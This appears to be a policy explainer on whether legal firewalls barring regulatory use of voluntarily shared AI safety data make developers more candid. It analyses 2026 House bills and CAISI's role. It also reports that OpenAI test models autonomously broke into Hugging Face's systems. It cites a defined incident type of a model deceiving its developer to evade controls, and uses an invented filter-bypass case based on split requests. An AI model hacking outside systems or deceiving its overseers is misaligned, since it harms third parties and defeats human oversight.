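# Do use-restriction firewalls on voluntarily shared safety data make AI developers more candid?

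## What a use-restriction firewall is and what it is supposed to achieve

A use-restriction firewall, or firewall for short, is a legal rule that lets a government evaluator receive information from a company while barring regulators from using that information against the company. American law already has such rules, or similar ones, in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, medicine and aviation. Bills before Congress in 2026 would add one for AI, covering what developers voluntarily tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The firewall is meant to encourage candor, so that companies tell the evaluator fully, promptly and accurately what they know, especially unfavorable findings. The drawback is that some of those findings may be evidence of a violation, and regulators could not use them against the company.

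Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a new model. The model has a filter that blocks requests for help breaking into computer networks, and the company has assured the public that the filter works. Then its own testers find that the filter fails when a user splits the request into harmless-looking steps. In 12 of 30 tries, the model helps with the whole intrusion. The company's current model, which millions of people use, has the same filter. The engineers have a partial fix. CAISI is testing the new model that week and has not found the problem. The company has to decide whether to tell CAISI, and a use-restriction firewall is meant to change that decision.

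If the company emails CAISI about the failing filter, CAISI can check whether the fix holds and look for the same weakness in other companies' models. But the company's lawyer will notice that the email is also dated proof that the company knew the filter was failing on a product it was selling with a promise that the filter worked. A state attorney general could use that email in a consumer-deception case. If the company keeps quiet, it sends no such record outside the company, but CAISI may never find out about the weakness.

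### The developer, the evaluator and the regulator

The company in this case is a frontier developer, one of the few that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. CAISI is an evaluator, which tests models but has no power to punish. The state attorney general is a regulator, which here means any body that can set binding rules, investigate or penalize.

These roles are less separate in government than the definitions suggest. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement does not cover what those officials may later do with what they have seen. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to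 write CAISI into law, has called its evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", as MeriTalk reported. He may only have meant that regulators would borrow CAISI's test methods, which requires no company secrets, but a cautious lawyer would still ask whether regulators would also see company information.

An evaluator with access to a model can learn a good deal by itself, but it depends on the developer for much of the rest. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can measure the underlying capabilities and risks. But testing a model without its filter can't show whether the filter on the public version holds, which is the whole problem in the invented case. Testers also can't learn from the model itself about failed tests on earlier versions, incidents inside the company, or workarounds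 that staff already know about. The developer has also had months with the model and has far more money. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

### Five protections that are easy to confuse

A promise to keep a company's submission confidential usually does not stop regulators from using it, though the company may assume that it does. Confidentiality is one of at least five protections that a law or contract can offer, and each prevents something different.

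| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidentiality rule | The evaluator making the information public | The government acting on it and, depending on the wording, one agency passing it to another |
| Exemption from public-records requests | A journalist, rival or campaigner obtaining the document under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) or a state equivalent | Officials releasing it by choice, a court or Congress demanding it, a regulator using it |
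| Immunity from lawsuits | Suits, often by private parties, over whatever the law lists | Investigations and penalties by regulators, unless the law lists those too |
| Safe harbor | Some or all of the penalty, if the company meets conditions such as prompt disclosure and repair | A regulator learning the facts, checking the conditions and punishing a company that missed them |
| Use restriction | A regulator using the shared information against the company that supplied it | Publicity, private suits, and a regulator proving the same facts from other evidence |

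"Immunity" can mean two very different protections. A law can protect a company from suits over the act of sharing, such as a suit by a customer whose data was shared. It can also protect the company from suits over the failure it reported, which is far more generous.

The safe harbor and the use restriction are the protections that matter to the lawyer worried about the attorney general. Under a safe harbor, the attorney general may read the email, but the company gets lenient treatment if it repaired the filter in time. A plain firewall bars the attorney general from using the email even if the company never repaired the filter. The firewall therefore protects the company more, but gives the government less leverage to get the filter repaired. A drafter can combine the two by making the firewall's protection conditional on a repair.

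Firewalls also differ in what they count as "use". The attorney general makes direct use of the email if she puts it in front of a judge. She makes derivative use of it if she learns from it that the filter is broken, has her staff try split requests on the public model, and sues based on their results. A firewall that covers only direct use allows that lawsuit, and the company may feel that it told her where to look. Extending the firewall to derivative use forbids the lawsuit, but an attorney general who found the flaw independently may then have to prove that she did not get the idea from the email.

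A use restriction can also come from a contract. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* is the contract for a research program in which outside organizations submit AI systems for testing. It includes a statement that the program will not test those systems for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". This limits use, but only weakly, because the statement appears in the contract's opening recitals, which normally explain a deal's purpose without creating duties. The statement also describes only NIST's own program, and a state attorney general, who never signed the contract, is not bound by it.

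### What candor consists of

"More candid" can mean at least six things, and a firewall could improve one of them and leave the others where they were. In the case of the broken filter they come apart like this:

- Whether the company shares anything. CAISI either hears about the filter or does not.
- Completeness. The company might report the failure on the new model and leave out that the same filter protects the current one.
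- Speed. It might write the next morning, or five weeks later when the fix is out.
- Severity. It might send CAISI forty minor glitches and keep back the one finding that matters. Anyone counting reports would be impressed.
- Accuracy. "Rare failures under unusual conditions" is a poor description of 12 in 30.
- How hard the company looks in the first place. If its testers had never tried splitting requests, it would have had nothing to report, and could have claimed truthfully to have disclosed everything it knew.

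Some of these are easier to check than others. An evaluator can see from its own files whether a company shares and, if it knows when the company made a discovery, how quickly. It can test accuracy by repeating the experiment. Completeness and severity are harder to check because someone needs access to internal records to compare what the company sent with what it knew.

Search effort is probably the most valuable of the six and the hardest to observe. When knowing about a failure creates legal risk, a company can protect itself by not looking. A firewall that reduces this risk might therefore lead companies to test more, which would be more valuable than faster communication. It would also make failure counts harder to interpret, because a doubling in reported failures could reflect greater openness, harder testing or worse models.

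### The case for a firewall and the case against

The best argument for a firewall is that the regulator gives up nothing it would otherwise have had. Without the rule, the company stays silent, and neither CAISI nor the attorney general learns that the filter is broken. The rule lets CAISI find out and press for a repair, which makes the public safer and leaves the attorney general no worse off.

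Critics can answer that the company chooses which facts the firewall covers. If sharing a fact makes it harder to use as evidence, a company that has committed a violation has a reason to share it before an investigator asks about it. The company could then contest the use of facts that would have come out anyway through a whistleblower, a subpoena or a mandatory report. The resulting loss of enforcement is the shield effect.

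The first argument is right about findings that the company would otherwise have kept to itself, and the second about findings that a regulator would otherwise have obtained. A firewall's effect therefore depends on how much of each kind it covers, which is set by its wording, especially on derivative use and mandatory reports. It also depends on whether developers stay quiet because they fear regulators. If they mainly fear rivals, the press or private lawsuits, a firewall shields them from regulators without making them more candid.

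### How voluntary sharing works in December 2026

Developers share information with CAISI under voluntary agreements. The Commerce Department set up the center as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release, and it planned to suggest ways to make the models safer, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the older ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

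Since then the center has become less transparent. Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably follows a White House instruction, mentioned in GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*, that agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". ABC News reported that, as of early November, the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports. Its independence is also in doubt, since Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that three senior officials are due to move there.

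A second channel dates from June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help choose those partners. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies that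 join could still face more probing questions about training data and the results of their own attack tests. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The order contains no firewall. It makes government access subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", among others, so the framework could include a limit on regulatory use. But section 5 leaves every agency's legal authority intact and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. A firewall that reliably binds state attorneys general would need an act of Congress. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, while NIST has only a consulting role. A statute that protected only what companies tell CAISI would therefore not cover what they tell the NSA.

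The public does not know whether the framework itself limits regulatory use. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). More than two dozen organizations from left and right have asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for it. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It cited the FOIA exemptions for classified material, material protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that even the range of models covered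 is unknown. Anyone drafting a firewall now cannot tell whether it would repeat, strengthen or contradict terms that developers have already accepted.

Britain's AI Security Institute and external auditors may also receive bad news from developers. In October the administration dropped its request that developers not give the institute new models before release, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that includes independent audits, as Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under dates the White House published on December 3, each company is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls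 by January 31, reports Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The auditors may well hear about a broken filter before CAISI does, and a firewall written only for government evaluators would not cover what the company told them.

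## Reading a firewall clause: the American AI bills of 2026

Two House texts from June 2026 contain a firewall in nearly identical words, and a third, from July, contains none. The longest of the three is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its firewall, part of one sentence in proposed section 5304(d), would bar any federal, state, local or tribal government from using what a company gives CAISI to regulate the company's related activity. Whether this would help the company with the broken filter depends on how CAISI learned of the problem and on several points that the sentence leaves open.

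### Eight questions for any firewall clause

Anyone drafting or judging a firewall can put the same questions to it:

- Which information does the clause cover? It may cover everything a company sends the evaluator, only what the company volunteers, or only what it sends for a stated purpose.
- Who has to supply the information? The same test result can come from the developer, an outside auditor or an employee.
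- Whom does the clause bar? State attorneys general, foreign governments and private plaintiffs can all act on bad news, and a clause may reach some of them and miss others.
- Which uses does it bar? An official can use information to write a rule, refuse a license, sue over a past violation or decide whom to inspect.
- Does it cover derivative use as well as direct use?
- What exceptions does it make? Likely candidates are emergencies, crimes, false statements and facts that the regulator already had.
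- How long does it last, and what happens afterward to information that the government still holds?
- What happens if an official ignores it? If a court can still admit the evidence, the company has to rely on the official's good behavior.

### The clause in the Great American AI Act draft

Section 5304(d) covers information that a company supplies "pursuant to subsection (c)", which lists CAISI's 27 duties. Most involve voluntary work such as testing models and writing guidelines, but one is to oversee compulsory audits. CAISI would license outside auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations, and the largest developers would have to hire one. CAISI would then receive the audit results and refer matters to the US Attorney General for enforcement. Read literally, the draft requires CAISI to send enforcers some information that they are not allowed to use.

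A court would probably avoid that result by limiting the bar to volunteered information, and other parts of the draft support that reading. Section 112 gives audit reports their own FOIA exemption, which would be unnecessary if section 5304(d) already covered them. It also penalizes developers for material misstatements in the reports they file after an audit, and nobody could enforce that penalty without using the reports. Still, a developer facing a large penalty would point out that the clause doesn't contain the word "voluntary".

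The clause protects whoever supplied the information, which may not be the developer. A "covered entity" can be a company, a nonprofit or a consortium that is able to develop or evaluate advanced AI, and governments may not use the information to regulate an activity of "such entity". If an outside testing firm sends CAISI its own findings about the filter, governments may not use them to regulate the testing firm, but the clause does not protect the developer. The developer could gain some protection by sending the same findings itself. An employee who writes to CAISI independently is probably not a covered entity, so regulators could use a whistleblower's report.

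The list of barred governments covers every level of government in the United States but no foreign governments, although the draft has CAISI coordinate with counterpart institutions abroad. It also leaves out private plaintiffs, so a customer who obtained the email in a lawsuit could use it.

The clause also does not stop CAISI from passing the email to another agency, as long as nobody publishes it or uses it to regulate. This is a practical concern because the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer might worry about who reads its email even if none of the readers may use it to regulate.

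The draft does not define "regulate". The word clearly includes writing rules and granting licenses, but it may not include a state attorney general's suit over a false advertisement, since the attorney general could argue that the suit punishes a past deception and does not regulate a model. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has a very similar bar, avoids this doubt by mentioning enforcement actions.

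A broad reading of "regulate" creates a different problem, because it could obstruct rules that apply to the whole industry. Suppose CAISI learns from one developer that a common type of filter fails, and an agency then requires better filters from every developer. The agency would be regulating the developer that disclosed the failure, and that developer could object that the rule is based on protected information. The agency might have to rebuild its case from public tests or abandon the rule.

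The draft has no rule on derivative use. If the attorney general sued based on her own tests of the public model, the draft doesn't settle who would have to prove where she got the idea. If she did get it from the email, the draft provides no remedy, such as excluding the evidence, penalizing her or letting the company sue.

The only exception is consent, which applies to publication but not to regulatory use. Emergencies, crimes and false statements are not excepted. If a developer told CAISI during testing that a released model could give real help with a biological weapon, then on a literal reading the Commerce Department could not rely on that disclosure to order the model withdrawn.

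The clause also has no exception for facts a regulator learns from another source. If the company told CAISI about the filter in March and a customer complained to the attorney general in April, the company could claim that the information was protected. That claim should fail, since the attorney general would be relying on the complaint, not the email, but an explicit exception could have prevented the dispute.

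The whole section expires three years after enactment, with no rule for information that CAISI already holds. A company that shares a finding in the first year cannot tell whether a regulator may use it in the fourth. The general federal deadline for civil-penalty suits is five years, so regulators could still sue over some violations when the bar on using the information ended. A careful lawyer would give the protection less weight from the start, and even less as the end date approached.

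### One broken filter, three routes to the government

In the earlier example, a filter fails in 12 of 30 tries on a model already in public use. If the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, the draft's threshold for audits, the government could learn of the failure in three ways. CAISI receives the news in each case, but a state attorney general's options depend on how the news arrives.

| Route | Does the bar protect the developer? | What a state attorney general could do |
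| --- | --- | --- |
| The company emails CAISI voluntarily during testing | Yes, if "regulate" includes enforcement | Sue on evidence she found independently. She could not rely on the email, and the company might challenge tests that it inspired |
| The company files the incident report that section 111 requires | Probably not, because the duty to report comes from section 111 and not from subsection (c) | Opt in to receive the report, seek up to $1 million a day if it is late or missing, and probably cite it in a deception case |
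| A licensed auditor finds the failure and describes it in its report | No, because the auditor supplied the report | Opt in to receive the report, and sue if it shows that the company broke the audit rules or departed from its own published safety framework |

The first two routes overlap more than they seem to. Section 111 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which the draft defines to include "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", with no minimum severity. A filter that fails 12 times in 30 fits that definition, so the company may have to tell CAISI about it. If developers must report most safeguard failures, the firewall covers little of the bad news that CAISI most wants. It would mainly protect other disclosures, such as early results on what a model can do or doubts about a test method.

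The company might also try to exploit the overlap by emailing CAISI the morning after the discovery and filing the mandatory report two weeks later. If the attorney general cited the report, the company could argue that the information was already protected when she received it. The better reading is that the bar applies to a particular submission and not to the underlying fact, so the mandatory report would remain usable. But the draft does not establish this, and a company with millions of dollars at stake would have good reason to litigate it.

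The developer's reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the bill text, the report goes to a law enforcement agency, but under the sponsors' explanation of the draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it goes to CAISI. A report to law enforcement would clearly fall outside the firewall, while a report to CAISI would raise the same argument as any other incident report.

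Under the audit route, the auditor sends CAISI its report, and the developer then has 30 days to send its own report summarizing the key findings. Since the developer supplies the second report and audit oversight is one of the duties in subsection (c), the firewall, read literally, would cover that report. A sentence about the filter would then be protected in the developer's report even if the same sentence were usable in the auditor's. The state attorney general could rely on the auditor's report, which she has a right to receive if she opts in. She has no such right to the developer's report, where she might learn what the company promised to fix.

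### H.R. 9363 keeps the bar

Obernolte also sponsors H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, a shorter bill that would write CAISI into law without the audits and incident reports. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the bill's original text, keeps the firewall. It bars the same governments from using a company's information to regulate that company's related activity.

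The clause works better here because the bill removes most of the conflict between sharing and enforcement that the June draft had. The center would have no auditors to oversee and no duty to refer anyone for enforcement, and its director would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Developers would submit models for testing under voluntary agreements. The protection also lasts five years instead of three, though the bill again has no rule for information the center still holds when the period ends.

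The bill still doesn't define "regulate" or deal with derivative use, and it adds new gaps. It protects only entities able to develop or evaluate a "covered artificial intelligence system", a term for which officials have 180 days after enactment to publish a definition. A company that shares a finding before the definition is published cannot be sure that it qualifies.

The clause also covers what a company gives "the Director", while the June draft refers to the center as a whole. A court would probably treat the two as the same, but a company might be cautious about what its engineers tell a junior tester.

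H.R. 9363 leaves developers more exposed to foreign regulators than the June draft did. It expressly lets the director share information with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law treats as adversaries. The firewall would not stop a foreign government from acting on what it received. A developer that sells its model in Europe could tell CAISI about the filter and then face questions from a European regulator.

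The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in late June. The markup record lists seven amendments to the replacement text. Three passed, and sponsors withdrew the other four. None of the amendment descriptions mentions the firewall. The committee also approved H.R. 9333, which would have NIST set up a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws. H.R. 9363 protects only what a company gives the center's director to carry out the center's duties, so a report to the flaw program might need separate protection.

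### The FRONTIER Act drops it

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill grew out of the June draft's framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It keeps the draft's incident reports and audits but has no firewall.

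Instead, the bill limits access and public disclosure. Only staff with a specific need to know may see incident reports, and audit assessments are exempt from FOIA. Neither limit stops enforcement. The US Attorney General can demand an unredacted audit assessment, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive incident reports and assessments. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

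Leaving out the firewall makes sense for a law about mandatory reports, because companies have to file them anyway. But the FRONTIER Act also shortens the list of what is mandatory. A failed safeguard no longer counts as a critical safety incident by itself. The new definition covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their alteration or theft
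- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Developers have 72 hours to report such an incident, compared with 15 days in the draft. But the company with the broken filter would probably have nothing to report, unless the failure had led to one of these events. It might have to publish some of its findings when it released the new model, because the Act requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. Until then, telling CAISI would be voluntary, and nothing in the Act would protect the email. The June draft probably made this disclosure mandatory and allowed it to be used against the company. The FRONTIER Act would also allow that use but would make the disclosure optional, so the company would have both a reason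 and a right to keep quiet.

If Congress passed both bills, voluntary information would go to the center's director at NIST, protected by H.R. 9363's firewall, while mandatory reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no firewall. Separate recipients would make it easier to tell which rules applied to a document, though a company could still send the same fact to both officials.

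The combination would create a more dangerous problem in an emergency. Suppose a developer's voluntary disclosure to CAISI contained the best evidence that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model, but H.R. 9363, read literally, would forbid the Secretary from using that evidence. The Secretary would have to find other evidence before suspending the model, and might have to show that the protected disclosure had not led to it.

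### Earlier bills and the Latta amendment

The plan to write CAISI into law is older than these bills. The June draft includes text from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes as a longstanding bipartisan measure. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, led the 2024 version, S. 4178. The House counterpart was H.R. 9497, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024, and H.R. 9363 reuses its title in the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability". Neither 2024 bill became law.

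This history explains the center more than it explains the firewall. The firewall's closest model among enacted laws is the 2015 cybersecurity law, which bars the same levels of government from using shared threat information "to regulate". The June draft would also extend that law to 2035.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, took a different approach, through competition law, in his amendment to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). AI companies that agree with each other to delay a dangerous model could face an antitrust suit, because competitors normally may not coordinate releases. Latta's amendment would give them a defense if they acted in good faith and first sent the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

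The two agencies could use the notice "solely for the purpose of subsection (b)", which lets them ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Latta's amendment forbids every other use, whereas the CAISI clause in section 5304(d) forbids only one, which it describes loosely. An official reading the amendment would not have to work out what "regulate" means. The amendment also covers information derived from the notice, if it would reveal what the notice said. That goes further than either CAISI clause, although it may not cover independent evidence that an agency found by following up the notice.

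Latta's permitted use is a form of enforcement. If two companies used a safety agreement as cover for limiting competition, the FTC could use their own notice to stop them. The companies still have a reason to file, because without a notice they lose the antitrust defense for a coordinated delay. A drawback of the limit is that, read literally, it would let the agencies use a notice to seek an injunction but not to prosecute a crime the notice revealed.

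A similar clause for CAISI would list what the center may do with a company's information, such as testing models and helping to repair them. But the list would have to be complete. If the drafters forgot to include warning other developers that use the same filter, CAISI could not warn them.

### The arguments over the bills, and where they stand

The sponsors have said little about the firewall itself. Trahan's summary of the June draft covers the center's duties, budget and hiring powers but omits the bar on regulatory use. The closest the sponsors come to giving a reason is in the bill texts, where the draft lists helping companies to "share information with the government" among the center's purposes and H.R. 9363 has a similar aim. Obernolte has defended the FRONTIER Act on other grounds, saying that it focuses on the largest developers while "requiring transparency, independent evaluation,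 and timely reporting of serious safety incidents", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry critics objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Acting on either complaint would change what the firewall does, although neither is about the firewall itself. If industry persuades Congress to cut mandatory reports, more disclosure will be voluntary and the firewall will cover more information. Regulators could obtain more facts without relying on voluntary disclosure if the safety group gets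 stricter duties.

The dispute over state laws matters for the same reason. The June draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

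Both texts leave general consumer-protection law in place, so a state attorney general could still bring a deception case. But she would lose the reports that developers now owe under state law and would depend more on federal reports to learn that a filter had failed. If Congress also added a firewall and a short list of incidents that developers must report, the shield effect would grow.

None of the bills was close to becoming law when last reported. Obernolte and Trahan released the June text for comment and have since introduced its frontier-safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act. That bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). H.R. 9363 has its committee's unanimous support but no agreed budget. It authorizes $20 million a year, and Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it,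 according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In the Senate, Cantwell published her own principles for AI regulation in October, which include a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

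## Finding out why AI developers hold information back

The lawyer in the broken-filter case feared that a regulator would use the email. But the company might also have kept quiet for reasons that a firewall does little to address: because a rival could profit from the finding, because bad news would spoil a launch three weeks away, or because its testers had never tried splitting a request.

### Seven reasons for silence

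The reasons below resemble those that cybersecurity companies have given for not sharing threat data. The middle column shows how each applies to the broken filter.

| Reason | What holds the company back | What a firewall changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators | A state attorney general could cite the email in a deception case | Removes the fear, if "regulate" includes enforcement and the company believes the promise |
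| Lawsuits | A customer could obtain the email and sue | Nothing, unless the law also limits private suits |
| Competitors | A rival could learn how the company builds and tests its filters | Nothing. A confidentiality rule helps more |
| Publicity | The story could leak before the launch | Nothing. Confidentiality and a FOIA exemption help |
| Security | An attacker who got hold of the email would know how to beat the filter | Nothing. The evaluator has to store the email safely |
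| Cost | Engineers would spend days writing up the failure and answering questions | Nothing, and checking what the clause covers adds legal work |
| Not having looked | Nobody at the company knows that the filter fails | Something, if the company avoided the test because a bad result could become evidence |

Several reasons for holding back can apply at once, and a company shares only if the benefit outweighs all of them together. If the lawyer objects to the email because of the attorney general and the head of research objects because of rivals, a firewall satisfies only the lawyer, and the company still tells CAISI nothing. A company can also fear losing government sales, which is separate from the fear of regulation. An agency that reads about the filter may decide not to buy the model, and neither of the CAISI clauses clearly forbids that.

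Companies seldom explain why they withhold information, and when they do, they may give the most presentable reason. Researchers can learn more from when a company knew, whom it told, and what it cut for each audience. A company that shows everything to an outside evaluator and then trims the published version is probably not afraid of the evaluator. If a company discusses a failure with rivals through an industry body but not with the government, it probably isn't worried about rivals.

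### OpenAI did not know what its models had done

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The news came out in stages:

- The break-in took place around the weekend of July 11.
- On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had gone to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
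- On July 21 OpenAI announced that the models were its own.
- On August 5 it gave more details at Black Hat, a security conference.
- On August 26 it published a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a 91-page analysis the same day.

OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that the models behind the break-in were OpenAI's, by the count of Tom's Hardware. But OpenAI itself did not know this for about a week after the break-in, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the technical report. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) adds that OpenAI identified the models as its own only after Hugging Face had gone public. Fear of regulators can therefore explain at most a few days of the delay.

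A firewall like the one in H.R. 9363 would have done little about those few days either. The clause protects only what a company tells CAISI's director, and Hugging Face was the party that most needed to know. The legal danger also came largely from a possible prosecution or lawsuit. Hugging Face had already made a criminal complaint and might have sued, although its chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. The clause does not stop private suits, and the word "regulate" may not cover a prosecution.

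The five weeks after July 21 are a better case for a firewall. Other AI executives were demanding details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). The company promised a report after it finished a review with outside advisers. It may have needed the time, or it may have wanted to settle its account before anyone could hold an early version against it. If it was the second, a firewall could have let OpenAI give CAISI a rough account in July, even one with errors.

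In its report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company published this admission without a firewall. But it had asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, so they did not review the warning signs from earlier weeks, and the public has only the company's own account of them.

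In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, too, had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. They may have found this only when the news about OpenAI prompted them to check, or they may have known and not wanted to be the first to disclose it. A firewall could help only if they had known and stayed quiet for fear of enforcement.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed another problem, an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier (a filter that screens for dangerous material) that the company had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is close to the invented case of the broken filter, except that the engineers hadn't found the failure. More testing would have helped, but a firewall could encourage that only indirectly.

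Congress may still leave incidents like OpenAI's to voluntary disclosure. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the incident as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires companies to report only a short list of events, and only when they occur outside "structured testing". OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they broke out. A company in the same position could argue that it did not have to report the incident, and a firewall for voluntary information might then apply.

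### Anthropic told METR more than it told the public

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

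In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version it gave METR was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

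The public sentence was true of that indicator, but it left out the company's doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic was fairly candid with the evaluator and less candid with everyone else.

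METR did that review as part of a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which ran from August 12 to October 29. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

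The missing material fits that explanation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival would find all of these useful. A regulator deciding whether to intervene might too, but Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion, which seems unlikely if it mainly feared intervention.

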